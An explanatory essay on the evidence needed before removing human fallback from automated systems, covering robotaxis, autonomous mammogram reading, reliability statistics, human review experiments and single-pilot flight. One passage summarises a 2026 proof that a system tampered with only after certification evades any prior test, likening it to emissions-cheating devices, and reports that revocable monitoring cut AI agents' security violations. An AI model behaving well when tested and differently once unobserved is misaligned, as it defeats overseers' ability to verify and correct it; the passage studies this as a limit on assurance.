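# What evidence should be required before removing human fallback from an automated system

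## What human fallback does and what its removal has to show

Many automated systems have a human fallback, a person who approves, monitors, double-checks or takes over from the system, on site or remotely. A safety driver does this in a self-driving car, as does a doctor who signs a prescription that a program drafted. Fallback takes money and skilled time, and as machines improve, companies and health services want to do without it. Whether they should depends on what the person contributes, which is harder to establish than how well the machine performs.

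On 24 November 2026, the ride-hailing company Uber, the self-driving start-up Nuro and the carmaker Lucid announced that they had begun testing robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area with nobody at the wheel (Moon, 2026, *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*). Nuro had run the same cars around the clock for about a year with a safety operator in the driver's seat, according to *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026). The driverless tests cover Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. Uber's employees will ride first, and the companies plan to admit paying passengers in early 2027.

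The other decision concerns mammograms, the X-ray images that doctors use to screen for breast cancer. European screening programmes have every mammogram read twice. In September the Berlin company Vara announced a European certificate for software that reports some of them as normal without a radiologist looking at them. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, explains that this permission applies only to examinations that the software classes as clearly normal, and only within organised screening of the population, so it excludes women who come to a clinic with symptoms. Every other screening examination still goes to at least one radiologist. Constantin also points out that Vara's headline study tested a different mode of use. This leaves a gap in the evidence, because a result for one division of work between people and software does not by itself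 apply to another.

### Forms of fallback

The forms differ mainly in when the person acts and how long they have. With approval beforehand, such as the doctor's signature, nothing happens until someone agrees. That person can take time, and an error harms nobody unless they let it through. In live monitoring, the machine acts while a person, such as the safety driver, watches and is ready to step in within seconds on their own judgement.

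Takeover on request requires less of the person, who may look away until the system signals them to take over. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2022), a report by the public bodies that review the law in Britain, calls this signal a transition demand. It requires the signal to be clear, to reach more than one of the senses, and to leave the person enough time to understand what is happening around the car. But if the system fails to detect its own error, it sends no signal, and the person has no reason to look up.

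In second reading, a person judges the same case as the machine and someone compares the results. Later review happens after the output has taken effect, so it cannot prevent the error under review, but it can limit the damage and stop the error from being repeated. In remote assistance, a person who is typically in an operations centre advises a vehicle that cannot resolve a situation. This differs from remote driving, where the person steers the vehicle. A "driverless" car has lost the fallback of a person in the driver's seat, but it may still rely on remote assistance or other forms of human fallback.

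Removal can therefore be partial. An operator can take away one of several people, or take everyone away for some cases only. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a British trial of 700,000 women at 30 screening sites that is testing software in place of the second reader, while keeping the first. Vara's product removes both readers, but only for the scans that look safest. An operator can also remove people one place at a time. The robotaxi company Motional put its cars on Uber's app in Las Vegas in March 2026 with a human behind the wheel and took the human out on 2 December, according to *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (Modern Robotics, 2026). The cars serve the Strip, Downtown and one shopping area, but do not yet go to the airport.

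Another safeguard may do part of what the human did. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review*, notes that Vara also built a monitoring system to keep the software's readings accurate, and the company credits its certificate more to this system than to the model that reads the scans. The question in each case is what the person in that role was adding to everything else that stays in place.

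### What the person is worth

That contribution has two parts, and it is easy to count only one. A person behind a machine catches some of its errors. The same person also overrides some outputs that were correct. Let e be the share of cases in which the machine errs, c the share of those errors that the person catches and puts right, and w the share of correct outputs that the person wrongly overrides. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the number of errors that the fallback prevents per case is

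e × c − (1 − e) × w

For mammograms that software has reported as normal, e is the share in which there was a cancer, c is the share of those cancers that a radiologist would have found, and w is the share of the healthy women whom the radiologist would have called back.

Suppose, for illustration, that the machine errs in 1% of cases, and that the person catches 60% of those errors but turns 0.5% of the correct outputs into errors. In a million cases, the machine makes 10,000 errors and the person catches 6,000 of them, but the person also introduces 4,950 errors into the 990,000 correct outputs. The person prevents a net 1,050 errors and so is worth keeping, though by a far smaller margin than the 6,000 catches suggest.

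Now suppose 5% of the cases belong to a group in which the machine errs 5% of the time, while its overall error rate stays at 1%. The machine must then err about 0.79% of the time in the remaining cases. The person's habits, c and w, stay the same.

| Cases | Machine's error rate | Errors per million, machine alone | Errors per million, machine and person | Errors the person prevents, per million |
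|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 10,000 | 8,950 | 1,050 |
| The group (5% of cases) | 5% | 50,000 | 24,750 | 25,250 |
| The other 95% | about 0.79% | about 7,900 | about 8,120 | about −220 |

In 95% of cases the person does slight harm, so removal is right. In the group that makes up the other 5%, removal would roughly double the errors. The overall figure of 1,050 does not reflect the person's effect in either set of cases. A decision based on that average would keep the person in place, which would protect the group but slightly harm the majority. If w rises from 0.5% to 0.65%, the person adds 435 errors per million cases overall, and a decision based on the average would remove them, even though they would still be preventing about 23,800 errors per million cases in the group.

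The formula also gives a break-even point. The person helps when the machine's error rate, e, is above w ÷ (c + w), which is about 0.83% with the original figures. The person would therefore help with a machine that has a 1% error rate, but not with one at 0.79%. Even a precise measurement of e can't show whether the person helps unless c and w are also known. Those two values depend on the person, the task and the workload, and have to come from experiments on people.

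The formula treats an uncaught machine error and a wrong override as equally harmful. If the uncaught error is k times as harmful, the first term is multiplied by k. In the 95% of cases where the person seemed to do harm, any k above about 1.05 makes the person worth keeping. Most people would consider a missed cancer much worse than a needless recall, so for screening the simple version is biased towards removal. But the formula also leaves out the person's time, which counts in favour of removal. Constantin describes a shrinking radiologist workforce and programmes that keep widening the ages they screen. If software takes over the normal scans, radiologists may find more cancers among the difficult ones, and e, c and w don't include that gain.

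### Three yardsticks

People who claim that a machine is ready to work alone usually say it is "better than a human". That can be a comparison with at least three things: the average human who does the task today, a careful and competent human, or the human and the machine working together.

The two comparisons can give different results for the same machine. Suppose the average human in the example, working without the machine, errs in 2% of cases. The machine alone errs in 1%, half as many, but the machine with its human fallback errs in 0.895%. Removing the human therefore raises the number of errors by about 12%, which the comparison with the average human doesn't show. The human and machine together are the natural comparison for the decision to remove fallback, because that is the arrangement being ended. The net benefit of the fallback is the error rate of the machine alone minus the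 error rate of the pair.

There are still reasons to compare a system with the average human or with a careful and competent one. The average human matters when a driverless car would replace an ordinary driver. Developers who answered the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's consultation argued that a higher initial standard would delay the benefits, and the British motor industry's trade body warned of "needless casualties" in the meantime. The argument for the careful and competent human is that the average includes drunk, drugged and disqualified drivers. The Commissions observe that if a machine only had to match the average, it could cause the same collisions as those drivers, and collisions for which courts now send people to prison would count as an acceptable part of the enterprise. Of 89 respondents, 24 preferred "safer than the average human driver" and 22 "as safe as a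 competent and careful driver". Five wanted a standard based on accidents in which the driver is at fault, and the rest proposed variations or something else. The Commissions concluded that the choice was political and belonged to ministers.

Thatcham Research, a British centre that tests vehicles for insurers, proposed a benchmark close to the third yardstick, a competent human driving a car with the most advanced driver assistance on the market switched on. The human drives and the machine helps, the reverse of a machine with a safety driver, but the reasoning is the same in that the fair comparison is with the best available combination of human and machine.

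Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, show how automated cars can look safer when they are compared with a weaker alternative. They imagine automated cars with a fatality rate 10% below that of human drivers. The whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which every automated car has and many older cars lack. Switching on the computer driver makes these cars more dangerous than they would be with a human driver and the same brakes. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They also cite an analysis by Goodall in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than with it off, after adjustment, although the cars were still said to be much safer than the American fleet as a whole.

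Whichever benchmark is used, it has to reflect the same conditions the automated system operates in. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. A car that keeps to easy roads could therefore look several times safer than the average driver without driving any better.

### How a good average misleads

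An error rate is an average over a set of cases, so the first question is which cases it covers. A system's operating domain is the stated range of places, conditions, people and tasks for which it is approved. Motional's cars, for example, are approved for the Strip but not the airport, and Vara's software is approved for routine screening but not for women with symptoms. A good average within the domain is not evidence of how well the system works outside it, and even within the domain there are three ways to go wrong.

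Some subgroups of people or cases, such as children, patients with dark skin or trips at night, may do much worse than the rest. The group in the worked example is one such subgroup, and it made up only 5% of cases. Koopman and Widen give a deliberately extreme example in which automated cars halve total deaths but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. In a less contrived example, which they quote from Goodall, the cars kill 1,000 fewer of their occupants and 100 more pedestrians, which saves 900 lives overall but leaves pedestrians worse off. In London in 2019, Transport for London counted 3,147 deaths and serious injuries among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists and 575 among people in cars, so a measure that centred on occupants would miss most of the harm there.

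The cases can also change after the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. It occurs, for example, when a hospital buys a new scanner, or when a robotaxi company that gathered its evidence in four cities opens in a fifth. The wider age range in breast screening is another example, because the software receives images of women unlike those in earlier tests. The average from the earlier tests may have been accurate for the old mix of cases, but it doesn't measure performance on the new mix.

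Some conditions are too rare to appear often enough in ordinary test data, and the overall error rate hides failures in them almost completely. If a condition arises once in 100,000 cases and the machine always fails in it, it adds ten errors per million cases to a total of 10,000, a difference no ordinary test would detect. Yet a person who caught 60% of those errors would prevent 600,000 per million cases of that condition.

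Rare conditions can also affect many machines at once, which an average does not show. Koopman and Widen mention a power cut that puts out the traffic lights, an overloaded mobile network and a botched software update. Human drivers fail more or less independently, but every car in a fleet has the same computer driver, so the cars may fail in the same way in the same hour. Remote assistance is weakest at those times, because a staff that can help a few stranded cars cannot help several hundred.

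### Better on average, no worse anywhere

A proposal to remove the person can therefore rest on either of two claims. "Better on average" means that the machine alone makes fewer errors in total than the chosen yardstick across the operating domain. "No worse anywhere" means that it makes no more errors than the yardstick in any subgroup, place or condition within that domain. A machine that is no worse anywhere is also no worse on average, but a machine can be better on average and still be worse somewhere, as the worked example shows.

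The argument for requiring only a better average is that lives count equally. Kalra and Groves argued in 2017 that cars only 10% safer than human drivers should go on the road, because in each year spent waiting for better ones, people would die whom these cars would have saved. Holding them back to protect one group means accepting more deaths in total. But the people who bear the new risk are often not the people who benefit. A pedestrian, for example, did not choose the robotaxi and saves nothing on the fare. Koopman and Widen consider a better average necessary but not sufficient, and they cite a 2020 European Commission report which recommends that no category of road user should face a higher risk, even when total harm falls.

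No system could literally meet the standard of "no worse anywhere", though, because if the cases are divided finely enough, the machine will do worse in some of them by chance alone. The claim can be tested only if someone names the groups and conditions in advance and says how large a shortfall they would tolerate in each. Choosing the groups is partly a moral decision, and the Law Commissions name vulnerable road users and people with legally protected characteristics such as disability, age, race or sex.

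Fallback can also be removed for some cases and kept for others, which reduces the conflict. In the worked example, full fallback leaves 8,950 errors per million cases and no fallback leaves 10,000. Keeping human fallback for the group and removing it for everyone else leaves about 8,740, fewer than either. Letting software clear the plainly normal scans and send the rest to a radiologist follows the same approach. It works only if the system can identify, before it acts, which cases belong to the group, because no person will check a hard case that it mistakes for an easy one.

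## Statistical theory: how much trouble-free operation proves how much

The simplest evidence for removing a person is a record of trouble-free operation. Suppose a machine handles n cases, and in each one it has the same unknown probability p of failing, whatever happened in the others. The chance that all n cases go well is (1 − p)^n. A long clean record is unlikely if p is large, so anyone who sees one can rule out large values of p. By convention, statisticians rule out every value that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The upper bound is then the p that solves

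(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean cases the upper bound is 0.3%, and after 10,000 it is 0.03%. At 99% confidence, the bound rises to 4.6/n. One failure raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

The 95% means that a machine with a failure rate above the bound would have less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. It is not the probability that the machine is safe. The test can also reject machines that meet the bound. A machine that fails half as often as the bound allows has only a 22% chance of passing, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance.

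### Miles needed to match human drivers

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Commercial fleets now run far more than a hundred cars, so they would need less time to cover the same distance.

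Kalra and Paddock also asked how far cars that do have accidents would have to drive. Their results for deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes follow.

| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Injuries | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
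| Rate lower than the human rate, if the cars are really 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distance in the bottom row gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. It is about 6.2 × (1 − A) ÷ (A² × H), where H is the human rate and A is the true improvement as a fraction. Because A is squared, small improvements take far more driving to demonstrate. For cars that are 5% better, the distance rises from 11 billion miles to 215 billion, or nearly 10,000 years for the hundred-car fleet. Crashes and injuries are common enough to compare much sooner, but using them to draw conclusions about deaths requires assuming that the machine's crashes are no more likely to be fatal than people's.

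These figures are low estimates. Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as known and fixed, but many injuries and crashes go unreported to the police, and the death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A car that is as safe as the drivers of one year may be less safe than the drivers of the year it goes on sale. The human rate also includes motorcycles, which have about 20 times as many deaths per mile, so leaving them out lowers the benchmark and lengthens the test.

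RAND compares the machine with the average human driver. The gap can be much narrower when the machine is compared with the human and machine together, as in the earlier worked example, where the error rates were 1% and 0.895%. An experimenter would need about 105,000 cases handled by the machine alone, and as many handled by the pair, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

### What "everywhere" costs

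All of this concerns the average failure rate across all cases. Showing with 95% confidence that a machine fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. Showing the same for children, or for trips at night, takes about 3,000 failure-free cases within that group, because the rest of the record comes from other groups. Showing it for each of twenty separate subgroups takes about 60,000 cases in total.

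Whether that is enough depends on when the operator removes the person. If the person stays until all 20 subgroups pass, 3,000 cases each are enough, since an unsafe subgroup has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test. If the operator instead removes the person from each subgroup as it passes, the chances of a mistake add up. If all 20 subgroups had a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one would pass is 64%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error by 20 so that the 20 bounds hold jointly at 95%. Each subgroup then has to meet (1 − p)^n = 0.0025, which takes about 6,000 cases without a failure, or 120,000 in all.

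The correction grows slowly as subgroups are added. With 1,000 subgroups, it would require about 9,900 cases in each. The number of subgroups adds more to the total, because it rises quickly when characteristics are combined. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as night or day and wet or dry, make 1,024 combinations, which need about 3 million cases at 3,000 each.

Finding enough cases from a rare subgroup is harder still. If a subgroup makes up 0.1% of traffic, a random sample has to contain about 3 million cases to supply 3,000 from that subgroup. By the same reasoning, testing for road deaths against the same benchmark rate in conditions that make up 0.1% of driving would take 275 billion miles instead of RAND's 275 million. If testers seek out the rare cases deliberately, as when a hospital collects children's scans, 3,000 are enough again, but the testers have to know that the subgroup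 exists and be able to recognise its members. Statistical models that pool information across subgroups also need fewer cases, but they rely on the subgroups being similar, and the test was supposed to find out whether they are.

Requiring zero failures in every subgroup would also reject very good machines. A machine that fails in 1 in 10,000 cases in every subgroup, ten times better than required, will average six failures over 60,000 cases and has about a 1 in 400 chance of having none. A workable test has to allow some failures and use more cases to compensate. If each subgroup has about 7,750 cases and passes with up to three failures, the bound of 1 in 1,000 still holds with 95% confidence in each, and this machine passes all 20 tests about 85% of the time.

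### The case of ultra-reliable software

Aviation faced this problem long before robotaxis did. The most quoted requirement for critical systems in airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given system, and an aircraft has many such systems.

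In the same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long a direct test would take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. A tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a single failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years.

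They then examined two ways of shortening the wait. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. But the common faults appear early and the rare ones late, so each further gain takes longer. In one set of records that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures only 3.6 times longer. For six experimental programs, Butler and Finelli calculated that finding the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

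The other is redundancy. If three teams write separate versions of a program and the majority decides, the system fails only when at least two versions fail together. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict (cited in Butler and Finelli). One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. The same applies to a person who backs up a machine. If both have trouble with the same cases, multiplying the machine's error rate by the person's usual miss rate will overstate the safety of the pair.

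These arguments apply more strongly to some systems than to others. Butler and Finelli reserve the term ultra-reliable for systems that fail less than once in 10 million hours. At 25 miles per hour, human drivers have about 2.7 deaths in 10 million hours, so a car three times as safe would be near that threshold. Medical software with an error rate of 1% or 0.1% fails far too often to meet it. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in service but can be tested quickly. A program that receives one input a day, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need 1.3 years of testing instead of a million. Software that reads scans fits this exception, since a computer can process a large archive quickly. The supply of scans for which someone has established the right answer limits the test.

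The difficulty does not rule out measurement altogether. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that measuring software reliability is feasible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after 20 years and objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence that can be collected about it. They thought their basic message still held, but that cheap simulated testing had shifted some of the doubt from the number of tests to the test equipment and whether it detects failures.

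### Prior evidence about the design

Unlike the rule of three, Bayesian statistics takes account of what is known about a machine before the test. It starts with beliefs about how likely each possible failure rate is and revises them as results come in. The objection is that these beliefs must cover every possible failure rate, and many of them cannot be justified. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed a cautious version in which assessors state only the beliefs they can defend and assume the worst about everything else.

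Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this method to driving. Their assessor has a confidence θ, before any road test, that the car has reached its design goal, a death rate ε that is a hundredth of the human rate. The claim to be supported is that the rate is below p, the human rate. In the worst case consistent with that belief, the car has probability θ of only just meeting the goal and probability 1 − θ of only just failing the claim. For 95% confidence, the death-free miles needed come to

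ln[19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ] ÷ (p − ε)

where 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. With θ at 90% this gives 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. With θ at 10% it gives 476 million. An even belief, θ at 50%, gives about 273 million, which is almost exactly what RAND calculated without any prior belief.

Design evidence can cut the testing by three quarters, but this saving depends on the assessor already being 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than people. The road test raises confidence in the weaker claim only from 90% to 95%, so the conclusion depends mainly on the evidence for the initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional means because it doesn't depend on machine learning. The assessor would look at how many similar systems, verified in similar ways, later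 proved free of dangerous faults.

Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such records could support such strong beliefs. If a development method has succeeded in all of n previous projects and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes that is 11 in 12, and even that assumes the new project resembles the old ones. A mathematical proof of correctness applies to a formal description of the product, which may not match the product or the world. Combining these sources of evidence helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude that an airliner requires. The shortfall is smaller for a car that only has to match human drivers, so the Bayesian reply is stronger in that case.

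A single death also greatly increases the mileage the method requires. To support the claim that a car causes fewer than about four deaths per billion miles, the assessor with 90% prior confidence needs about 186 million miles if nobody dies, but 3.9 billion after one death. The increase is so large because, in the worst case, the good car that the assessor believed in was close to perfect, and such a car would be very unlikely to cause a death.

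### Independent trials, an unchanged system, an unchanged world

Every figure so far assumes that trials are independent, but in practice failures cluster. A storm affects every mile driven through it, and a badly adjusted scanner affects every image it takes. In the extreme, if cases always succeed or fail in blocks of ten, 3,000 cases without a failure amount to 300 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% instead of 0.1%.

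Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that if an assessor gives some weight to the possibility that successes come in runs, a growing record without failures first raises confidence in the system's reliability and eventually lowers it. This is because a very long clean record may mean that the tests were too easy, or that the people and equipment checking the results missed failures. Under some conditions, a record with a few isolated failures supports more confidence than a perfect one, because it shows that the tests can detect failures.

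Confidence does not decline in this way for software simple enough to be free of faults, but it can stop rising. Suppose an assessor is 70% confident that the software has no faults and sees a 10% chance that outcomes cluster. Under Salako and Zhao's worst-case formula, confidence in the claim then levels off at about 87.5%, however long the test continues. To raise it further, the assessor needs a different kind of evidence, such as evidence that the test cases resemble real use.

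The system also has to stay the same while the evidence accumulates. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test miles support a reliability claim only if the cars drove them with the same version of the software. Taken literally, this requirement means that a company that updates its cars every month would have to restart its count of test miles every month. Most updates are meant to be improvements, but Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, with no limit on how much worse.

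Zhao and colleagues calculate a less drastic answer, which applies to both new software versions and new cities. Suppose a car has driven its 69 million death-free miles in one city. An assessor who is certain that the car will be at least as safe in the next city needs no further miles. One who is 99% sure needs about 19 million more, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million, well over twice the original test.

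That doubt is usually reasonable, because a failure rate describes a system in a particular environment. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others, and that nobody knew how to measure the "stress" of one environment to predict performance in another. Even within one city, roadworks, weather and traffic change.

### Adversaries who wait for the certificate

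Conditions can also change because someone is working against the test. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no test before certification, whatever its length or design, can detect an attacker who interferes with a system only after it is certified. Until then, the evaluator sees exactly what an untouched system would produce. Afterwards, the expected harm grows in proportion to the number of uses that nobody inspects. Singh compares this to the devices that let some cars pass emissions tests and then pollute on the road.

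The proof assumes that the attacker can tell when certification has happened and still has access afterwards, and that the evaluator doesn't keep monitoring and can't withdraw the certificate. A stricter test before certification changes none of these conditions, but continued monitoring does. In Singh's experiments with AI agents, a monitor with the power to revoke permission cut security violations from 12 to 3.8 per 24 task opportunities, although the agents also completed fewer tasks. Removing human fallback may remove the only person still monitoring the system. If nobody has both a motive and the means to attack, the theorem doesn't apply, but the ordinary problems of clustering and change remain.

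### Why a certificate needs a stated domain

A record with no failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate for the kinds of cases it contains, in the proportions in which they occurred. If a condition never comes up in 3 million randomly chosen cases, it probably accounts for less than one case in a million. But the record can't rule out any failure rate under that condition, even 100%, because n is zero and (1 − p)^0 equals 1 for every value of p.

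As testing continues, the conditions it has missed become rarer, but some always remain because nobody can list everything that might happen on a road or in a clinic. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) asks developers to make their claims explicit because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. For the removal of human fallback, an explicit claim specifies the operating domain, the software version and the highest failure rate that the evidence still allows in each listed subgroup. The statistics give no grounds for letting the system decide alone in cases outside that domain.

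## Experiments on whether people catch the machine's errors

Organisations seldom measure how many of a machine's errors its human reviewers catch. They may know how often reviewers override the machine, but unnoticed errors don't appear in the log. Suppose reviewers override 0.4% of outputs and are right every time. The machine might err in 0.5% of cases and the reviewers catch 80% of its errors, or it might err in 5% and they catch 8%. Similarly, when doctors sign nearly every prescription that a program drafts, the program may rarely err or the doctors may miss most of its errors.

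### Why people miss errors

A competent person can be a poor fallback for several reasons. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for independent evidence. Vigilance also drops when failures are rare, because someone who has seen a thousand correct outputs has little reason to examine the next one closely. Skills fade when the machine does the routine work. Some tasks leave too little time to intervene. For example, a safety driver who notices a danger has only seconds to understand it and act.

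Lisanne Bainbridge described several of these problems in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises her argument that automation turns people into supervisors and takes away the experience they need to step in when it fails. Improving a system can therefore weaken its human fallback, and a catch rate measured in the system's first year may overstate the rate in its fifth.

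### A planted-error test with programmers

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant errors and count how many of them people find. Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to write six small functions with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check that everyone could see in two, and passed the check but contained a silent defect in the other two. In a billing task, for example, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

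Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the billing task. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond the compulsory check, but in 23 they only did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those they misread it. A log of a reviewer opening the file and running a test is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer would have caught an error. Programming skill mattered more, with beginners fixing 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

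The experiment also offers weak evidence that people become less vigilant after the machine gets a task right. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, it matters most for reliable machines, whose failures may be thousands of correct outputs apart.

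The 39% figure is not a reliable estimate for other jobs. Four of the six outputs were defective, a far higher share than reviewers normally see, which probably made participants more alert than usual. But one participant admitted making less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. The range across defects, from 8% to 75%, is more informative because it shows that the same people with the same tools were a reasonable safeguard against one defect and almost none against another.

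### Whether the pair beats the machine alone

A comparison of overall performance accounts for the times people wrongly override the machine, which a catch rate leaves out. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

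When people alone outperformed the AI, combining the two beat both, with a gain of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI alone was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54. The second figure is the most direct experimental support for removing fallback because it compares the combination with the AI alone. It also suggests that human review will become harmful in more tasks as AI improves, unless people change how they review.

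One of the pooled experiments used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they must have overturned at least 5% of its correct answers, even if they caught none of its errors. In classifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine.

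Results varied widely around the averages, and almost all of that variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. The participants included doctors, students and online workers. The pooled experiments also measured performance over whole sets of test cases, so they give little information about rare conditions.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how experts use a machine's advice. They had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from past patients, with or without the AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. Five senior specialists supplied the reference answers. The AI, which saw only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

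Showing radiologists an AI's predictions moved their assessments about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when it was unsure. The radiologists on the whole gave the AI too little weight, so automation bias does not explain this result. They also counted some of the evidence twice, because they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading although both came from the same image.

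Having the clinical history brought the radiologists' assessments about 4% closer to the specialists' answers. Removing the radiologist would lose that benefit unless the software could use the history too. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a statistical combination of the radiologists' judgements and the AI's predictions scored 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own information properly. That supports removing people from some cases, provided someone has tested the rule for deciding which cases go to the AI.

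Other ways of combining people and machines do better. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI systems were more accurate than groups of either alone, because people and AI make different errors that partly cancel out. This arrangement is closer to a second reading than to approving the machine's answer. Poor results from doctors who see the machine's answer first are therefore weak evidence of how well doctors do when they read the case independently.

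### One pilot at the controls

In commercial aviation, by contrast, the regulator examined what each pilot does before deciding whether one could leave the cockpit. Large airliners in Europe need two pilots. Manufacturers have proposed letting one fly alone during cruise, relying on the autopilot and new monitoring systems, while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as having both pilots on duty. The resulting *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) drew on literature reviews, interviews, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

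In one experiment, described in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) put nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator. Each crew faced a passenger's worsening medical condition on one flight and the loss of two hydraulic systems on another. The resting pilot returned about two minutes after being called but was not supposed to take part in decisions until 15 minutes after the call, to allow for grogginess.

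Most pilots coped with the medical case, but three of the nine came close to their mental workload limit during the hydraulic failure. One accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first fault and noticed only because a second warning sounded. Another chose to divert to a closed airport and discovered the mistake while explaining the decision to the returning colleague. In the hydraulic scenario, six of the nine returning pilots did not fully observe the 15-minute rule, and several pilots called a fixed waiting time artificial. The researchers acknowledge that nine crews are too few to estimate a risk, but these are the kinds of errors a second pilot can catch.

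The final report identifies functions of the second pilot that available technology could not replace:

- **Noticing that the other pilot is ill or impaired.** In an earlier simulation, colleagues took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle incapacitation. No single instrument could detect every form of it, and a flight attendant who looks in every 15 minutes might be too late.
- **Cross-checking decisions and actions.** Software could check some predictable tasks, but not every decision, and a pilot who checks their own work may repeat the mistake.
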